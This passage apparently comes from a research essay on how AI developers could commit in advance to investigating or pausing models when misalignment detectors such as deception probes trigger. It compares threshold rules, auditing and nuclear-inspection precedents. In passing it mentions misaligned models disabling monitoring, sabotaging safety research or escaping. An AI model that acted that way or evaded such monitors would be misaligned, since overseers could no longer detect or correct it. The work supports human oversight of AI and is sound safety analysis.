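The posterior also depends on how misaligned models score, which is open to dispute too. In the running example their mean score is 2, so a score of 3 and a prior of 1% give a posterior of 36%. The posterior would be 11% if the mean were 1 and 48% if it were 3. A developer can change the estimated mean by choosing which deliberately misaligned models to test. It can also dispute the estimate in good faith. For example, if half of misaligned models were of the kind that Haralambiev says deception probes miss, and scored like harmless ones, the posterior would fall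 from 36% to 22%.

An FPR commitment can also fail after an alarm, because the developer could say that a recent update shifted every score and that the threshold needs resetting, which is sometimes true. Both kinds of commitment therefore need a rule against changing their inputs once the developer has seen the detector's output.

The FDA already asks drug companies to specify and justify the prior in a trial's protocol, and to describe the steps they took to avoid picking only favourable studies. The FDA's two-page summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), recommends submitting these details before the trial starts, to leave time for discussion. The guidance also distinguishes the prior that decides the result from other plausible priors that a company should use to test its design. A developer could similarly set its threshold using a prior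 of 1% and publish what that threshold would mean at priors of 0.1% and 10%.

The developer should still be able to update its prior for later models, but only for reasons from outside the detector, such as an incident or a change in training. A high score already enters the calculation through the likelihood ratio, so also changing the prior because of the score would count it twice.

### What an outside auditor could verify

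Suppose an auditor has a dated copy of the commitment and can run the detector. What the auditor can check depends on the form:

| Input | FPR commitment | Posterior commitment |
|---|---|---|
| How harmless cases score | Can test on cases of the auditor's choice | Can test on cases of the auditor's choice |
| How misaligned models score | Not needed for the threshold | Can test only on models made misaligned on purpose |
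| The prior | Not needed | Can confirm that the developer used the published figure, not that it is right |
| Whether the model triggered | Can compare two numbers | Can compare two numbers if every other input is fixed |

Zhang and colleagues set their probe's thresholds on neutral turns alone, so someone else could repeat that step without agreeing with them on what counts as deception. This advantage is smaller for whole models, because there are few of them and it is hard to confirm that they are harmless.

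In principle, an auditor could test posteriors by checking whether models rated at 20% turn out to be misaligned a fifth of the time. A developer that checked five models a year with a 1% prior and a 20% cutoff would get a trigger about once every 27 years, so this test would take centuries. Asking an expert for a probability directly may not work better. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), no cutoff on auditors' stated probabilities caught most of the sabotage without many false alarms.

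Nuclear inspection is a precedent for setting detection standards without estimating guilt. The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, analyses the technically plausible ways a country could obtain such material, without judging whether the country intends to use them. It can then set a target for each route, such as a required probability of detecting, within a certain period, the diversion of enough material for one bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that in 1977 advisers proposed numbers for both the detection probability and the false-alarm probability, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections rather than requirements.

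A country's record can still affect how intensively it is inspected, even though nobody publishes the probability that it is cheating. Where the IAEA has concluded that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it has been able to inspect some facilities less intensively. The comparison with AI is weaker on detection probabilities, because an inspector can use the sampling plan to calculate the chance of noticing a missing drum of plutonium, while a developer doesn't know its detector's TPR for natural misalignment.

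Auditors with limited time can also gain from committing in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect. If the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party obeys the law as long as any inspections remain. An auditor could likewise announce that it will recompute a random share of an AI developer's detector readings, including those that didn't trigger.

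### Naming a likelihood ratio

A commitment could specify how strong the evidence must be and leave the prior to each reader. Readers could then agree on how much evidence the detector provided, even if they disagreed about how likely the model was to be misaligned. In the running example, a promise to act when the likelihood ratio reaches 14.2 gives the same threshold as α = 1%. At that ratio, a reader with a prior of 10% would multiply odds of 1 to 9 by 14.2 and get a posterior of 61%, while a reader with a prior of 0.1% would get 1.4%.

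This form differs from an FPR commitment once the detector improves. If the mean scores of the two groups were 4 apart instead of 2, a 1% FPR would still put the threshold at 2.33, but the likelihood ratio there would be only 3.7, because a misaligned model would rarely score so low. The evidence needed to trigger a pause would become much weaker without anyone deciding that it should. A fixed ratio of 14.2 would move the threshold to 2.66, where the FPR is 0.4% and the TPR is 91%.

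A fixed likelihood ratio also limits the FPR. If every score above the threshold is at least k times as likely from a misaligned model as from a harmless one, the TPR is at least k times the FPR. Since the TPR can't exceed 100%, the FPR can't exceed 1/k. A ratio of 100 therefore caps the FPR at 1%, and in the running example the FPR is 0.05%.

The guarantee holds only if the developer has both distributions right, and it has little data on misaligned models. A likelihood ratio therefore avoids disputes about the prior but not about what misalignment looks like inside a model. A developer that wanted to avoid a trigger could understate how well its detector works. If it claimed that misaligned models had a mean score of 1 when the true mean was 2, its threshold for a likelihood ratio of 14.2 would rise from 2.33 to 3.15, and the share of misaligned models it caught would fall from 37% to 12%.

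### Naming a cost ratio and a range of priors

The developer could instead publish its ratio of C_M to C_F and a range of priors, and fix both before seeing the detector's output. It then needs a rule for cases where different priors in the range lead to different actions. Statisticians have studied a cautious rule called Γ-minimax (gamma-minimax), which picks the action that is best under the least favourable prior in the range. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) shows that upper and lower bounds on a probability are one way to define such a range.

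With a cost ratio of 50 and priors from 0.1% to 10%, the least favourable prior is 10%, because expected costs are highest there even with the best threshold. The rule therefore sets the threshold at 0.14, as someone with a 10% prior would, and triggers on 44% of harmless models. The bottom of the range has no effect. A developer that wanted fewer triggers would argue for lowering the top of the range. Lowering it to 2% would raise the threshold to 0.99 and reduce the false-positive rate to 16%.

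The range is more useful if the response depends on how far the priors agree. With the same numbers, even someone with a prior of 0.1% would want to pause a model that scored above 2.50, and even someone with a prior of 10% would leave alone a model that scored below 0.14. The developer could pause above 2.50, do nothing below 0.14 and investigate in between. It would immediately pause 31% of misaligned models and 0.6% of harmless ones, and investigate about 66% of misaligned models and 44% of harmless ones. A developer that lowered the bottom of the range to avoid pausing a model would still have to investigate it.

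That may be too many investigations. But the arrangement lets people with different priors see exactly where they disagree, and it requires more evidence only there.

### The minimax rule

If the parties can't agree even on a range of priors, they can use the minimax rule, which chooses the threshold with the lowest worst-case expected cost across all possible priors. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) notes that Γ-minimax becomes this rule when the range includes all priors, and the ordinary cost-minimising rule when it contains only one.

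The minimax threshold has a simple property. For any fixed threshold, the expected cost is a straight line when plotted against the prior, as *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) explains. The line starts at FPR × C_F, when no models are misaligned, and ends at (1 − TPR) × C_M, when all of them are. If the line slopes, one end is higher, and moving the threshold can lower that end. The worst case is therefore as low as possible when the line is flat:

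FPR × C_F = (1 − TPR) × C_M

*Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls this an equalizer rule and recommends it when nobody can determine the prior. With a cost ratio of 50, the running example's threshold is −0.26. The detector then triggers on about 60% of harmless models and misses 1.2% of misaligned ones, so its expected cost is 0.60 whatever the prior.

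The table compares expected costs, in units of C_F, under the different rules:

| True prior | Best threshold for that prior | FPR capped at 1% | Γ-minimax, priors from 0.1% to 10% | Minimax | Never respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 1% | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 3.1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 5.0 |

The minimax rule is nearly optimal if the true prior is 10%. At a prior of 1%, it leads to a greater loss than having no detector, and at 0.1% the loss is 12 times as great. The 1% cap, by contrast, is close to optimal at a prior of 0.1% but leads to a very large loss at 10%.

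The minimax rule needs no prior, but a developer that used it would act exactly as if its prior were 20%. That makes sense against an opponent who knows the threshold and decides whether to attack. It makes less sense when the uncertainty is about whether training happened to produce a misaligned model, since nothing suggests that training will produce the share of misaligned models that is worst for the developer. Even against deliberate attackers, a developer could do without a prior by limiting the probability of a false alarm instead. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) analyses a version of the problem in which the defender does this and knows nothing about how likely an attacker is.

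The minimax rule doesn't avoid the argument about costs either, since it triggers on 16% of harmless models at a cost ratio of 1 and on 75% at a ratio of 200. A developer is unlikely to promise to pause most of its harmless models, so the rule is a plausible trigger only for a response that burdens the developer very little.

### An FPR for investigating and a posterior for pausing

A commitment could also use an FPR for the decision to investigate and a posterior for the decision to pause. When deciding whether to investigate, the developer mainly needs to know how many investigations it will have to run, which the FPR helps it estimate. By the time it considers a pause, investigators have other evidence to combine with the score, and a pause is disruptive enough that the developer needs to know how probable misalignment is.

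Suppose the developer investigates any model above the threshold for a 10% FPR, which is 1.28 in the running example. It would investigate 76% of misaligned models and find evidence of misalignment in 80% of those. The table gives the probability of misalignment at each stage, for investigations that wrongly find evidence in 5% or 0.5% of harmless models:

| Prior | After the trigger | Investigation finds nothing (5% wrong findings) | Investigation finds evidence (5% wrong findings) | Investigation finds evidence (0.5% wrong findings) |
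|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 11% | 55% |
| 1% | 7% | 1.6% | 55% | 93% |
| 10% | 46% | 15% | 93% | 99% |

With a 20% cutoff for pausing, an investigation with few wrong findings removes most of the disagreement. People with any of the three priors would pause if it found evidence, and none would if it found nothing. With 5% wrong findings, someone with a prior of 0.1% would not pause even if the investigation found evidence. The prior therefore matters less when investigations are reliable, provided their errors are unrelated to the detector's.

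Someone with a prior of 10% would object to waiting at all, because for them the trigger alone implies a 46% chance of misalignment, more than twice the cutoff. A temporary hold, or a second, higher threshold for pausing at once, would address this objection.

People who want to release the model can also manipulate the second stage. The table assumes that investigators know their own error rates, but a real investigation will produce a mixture of logs, test results and opinions, and people can argue that these add up to 15% rather than 25%. The developer can reduce this freedom by fixing the prior beforehand. With a prior of 1%, the odds of misalignment after a trigger are about 1 to 13, so raising the probability to 20% takes findings at least 3.2 times as likely from a misaligned model as from a harmless one. The commitment could list in advance the kinds of finding that count as this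 strong, such as a reproducible attempt to disable monitoring.

### Greenblatt's objection to evidence from internals

All of these rules assume that people will act when a detector triggers. Ryan Greenblatt doubted this in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, a 2025 essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He starts from the hope that someone will catch a misaligned model, turn what they found into evidence others can understand, and so bring about a strong response, such as withdrawing the model. He thinks evidence from a model's internals alone probably won't achieve this.

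Greenblatt's main example is a method that reads a model's internal knowledge and flags an action as having terrible consequences that are unlikely to be an accident. Humans examine the action and can't see how it would do harm, even after an explanation. Greenblatt thinks the people in charge would not take drastic action even if theory and experiments supported the method extremely well, which he considers unlikely. He applies the same reasoning to a deception probe that is more active when a model gets a fake chance to escape. He argues that to justify a strong response, the evidence has to rest at some point on behaviour that many people can understand, and even that might not be enough.

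Greenblatt offers no data for this prediction about people, but recent events fit it fairly well. OpenAI's activation classifiers lead only to pauses of single activities, and the more disruptive pauses of 2026 followed bad behaviour.

One could reply that behaviour needs interpreting too. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, points out that developers infer alignment from a limited set of behavioural tests and rarely analyse that inference. But this concerns good behaviour, which a misaligned model could imitate, while Greenblatt is concerned with conspicuously bad behaviour, which is much harder to explain away. A stronger reply is that if a probe had repeatedly flagged models before they misbehaved, its results would be easier to believe the next time, though it might take many such cases. Greenblatt accepts that evidence from internals might suffice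 if it also predicted what the model did.

Greenblatt also makes an exception for "well-enforced preexisting commitments". He imagines a legally binding contract that a detector could trigger, which would work as a bet between people who are more and less worried about misalignment. His objection is about persuading people after an alarm, when there is more to lose by acting. A commitment requires persuading them earlier, before anyone knows which model will be affected.

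An FPR commitment fits this exception best. Deciding whether to pause only requires comparing the score with the threshold, and the less worried party can work out the expected cost beforehand. If a pause costs $100 million and that party is sure that every model is harmless, it expects a promise with α = 1% to cost $1 million per model. The expected cost of a promise to pause at a 20% posterior depends on whose prior the contract uses. It would be about $8 million per model with a prior of 10%, and about $8,500 with a prior of 0.1%. The parties would therefore have to agree on a prior, which a bet lets them avoid.

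A commitment to a posterior probability could avoid the objection if the contract fixed the prior and both score distributions, but it would then be equivalent to a fixed score threshold. If any of those inputs were left unspecified, the developer could reargue the case after the alarm, and Greenblatt predicts that evidence from internals would not be enough to win that argument. A likelihood ratio is somewhat better because the parties don't have to agree on a prior, but they could still dispute how misaligned models' scores are distributed.

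An FPR trigger that survives the objection can still be inaccurate. With a prior of 0.1% and α = 1%, more than 96% of triggers would be false, and a developer that had paused several harmless models would press to get out of the contract. That pressure would make it hard to keep the contract "well-enforced". Anthropic's promise to pause was voluntary, and the company replaced it in 2026.

An investigation costs less than a pause, so it is easier to enforce, and it can produce the kind of evidence Greenblatt thinks people need. He suggests using internal methods to find inputs on which a model does something plainly bad, but warns that enough searching might make any model look misaligned. Investigators should therefore run the same search on models they believe are harmless. If a search through 10,000 prompts produced an alarming response from 30% of those models, finding one in the suspect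 model would raise the odds of misalignment by at most a factor of 3.3.

Under a simple contract for an investigation, the developer could deposit money with a third party and lose it if a score crossed the threshold and no investigation took place by the deadline. The third party would need the score, the threshold and a dated report of the investigation, but would not have to decide how likely the model was to be misaligned.
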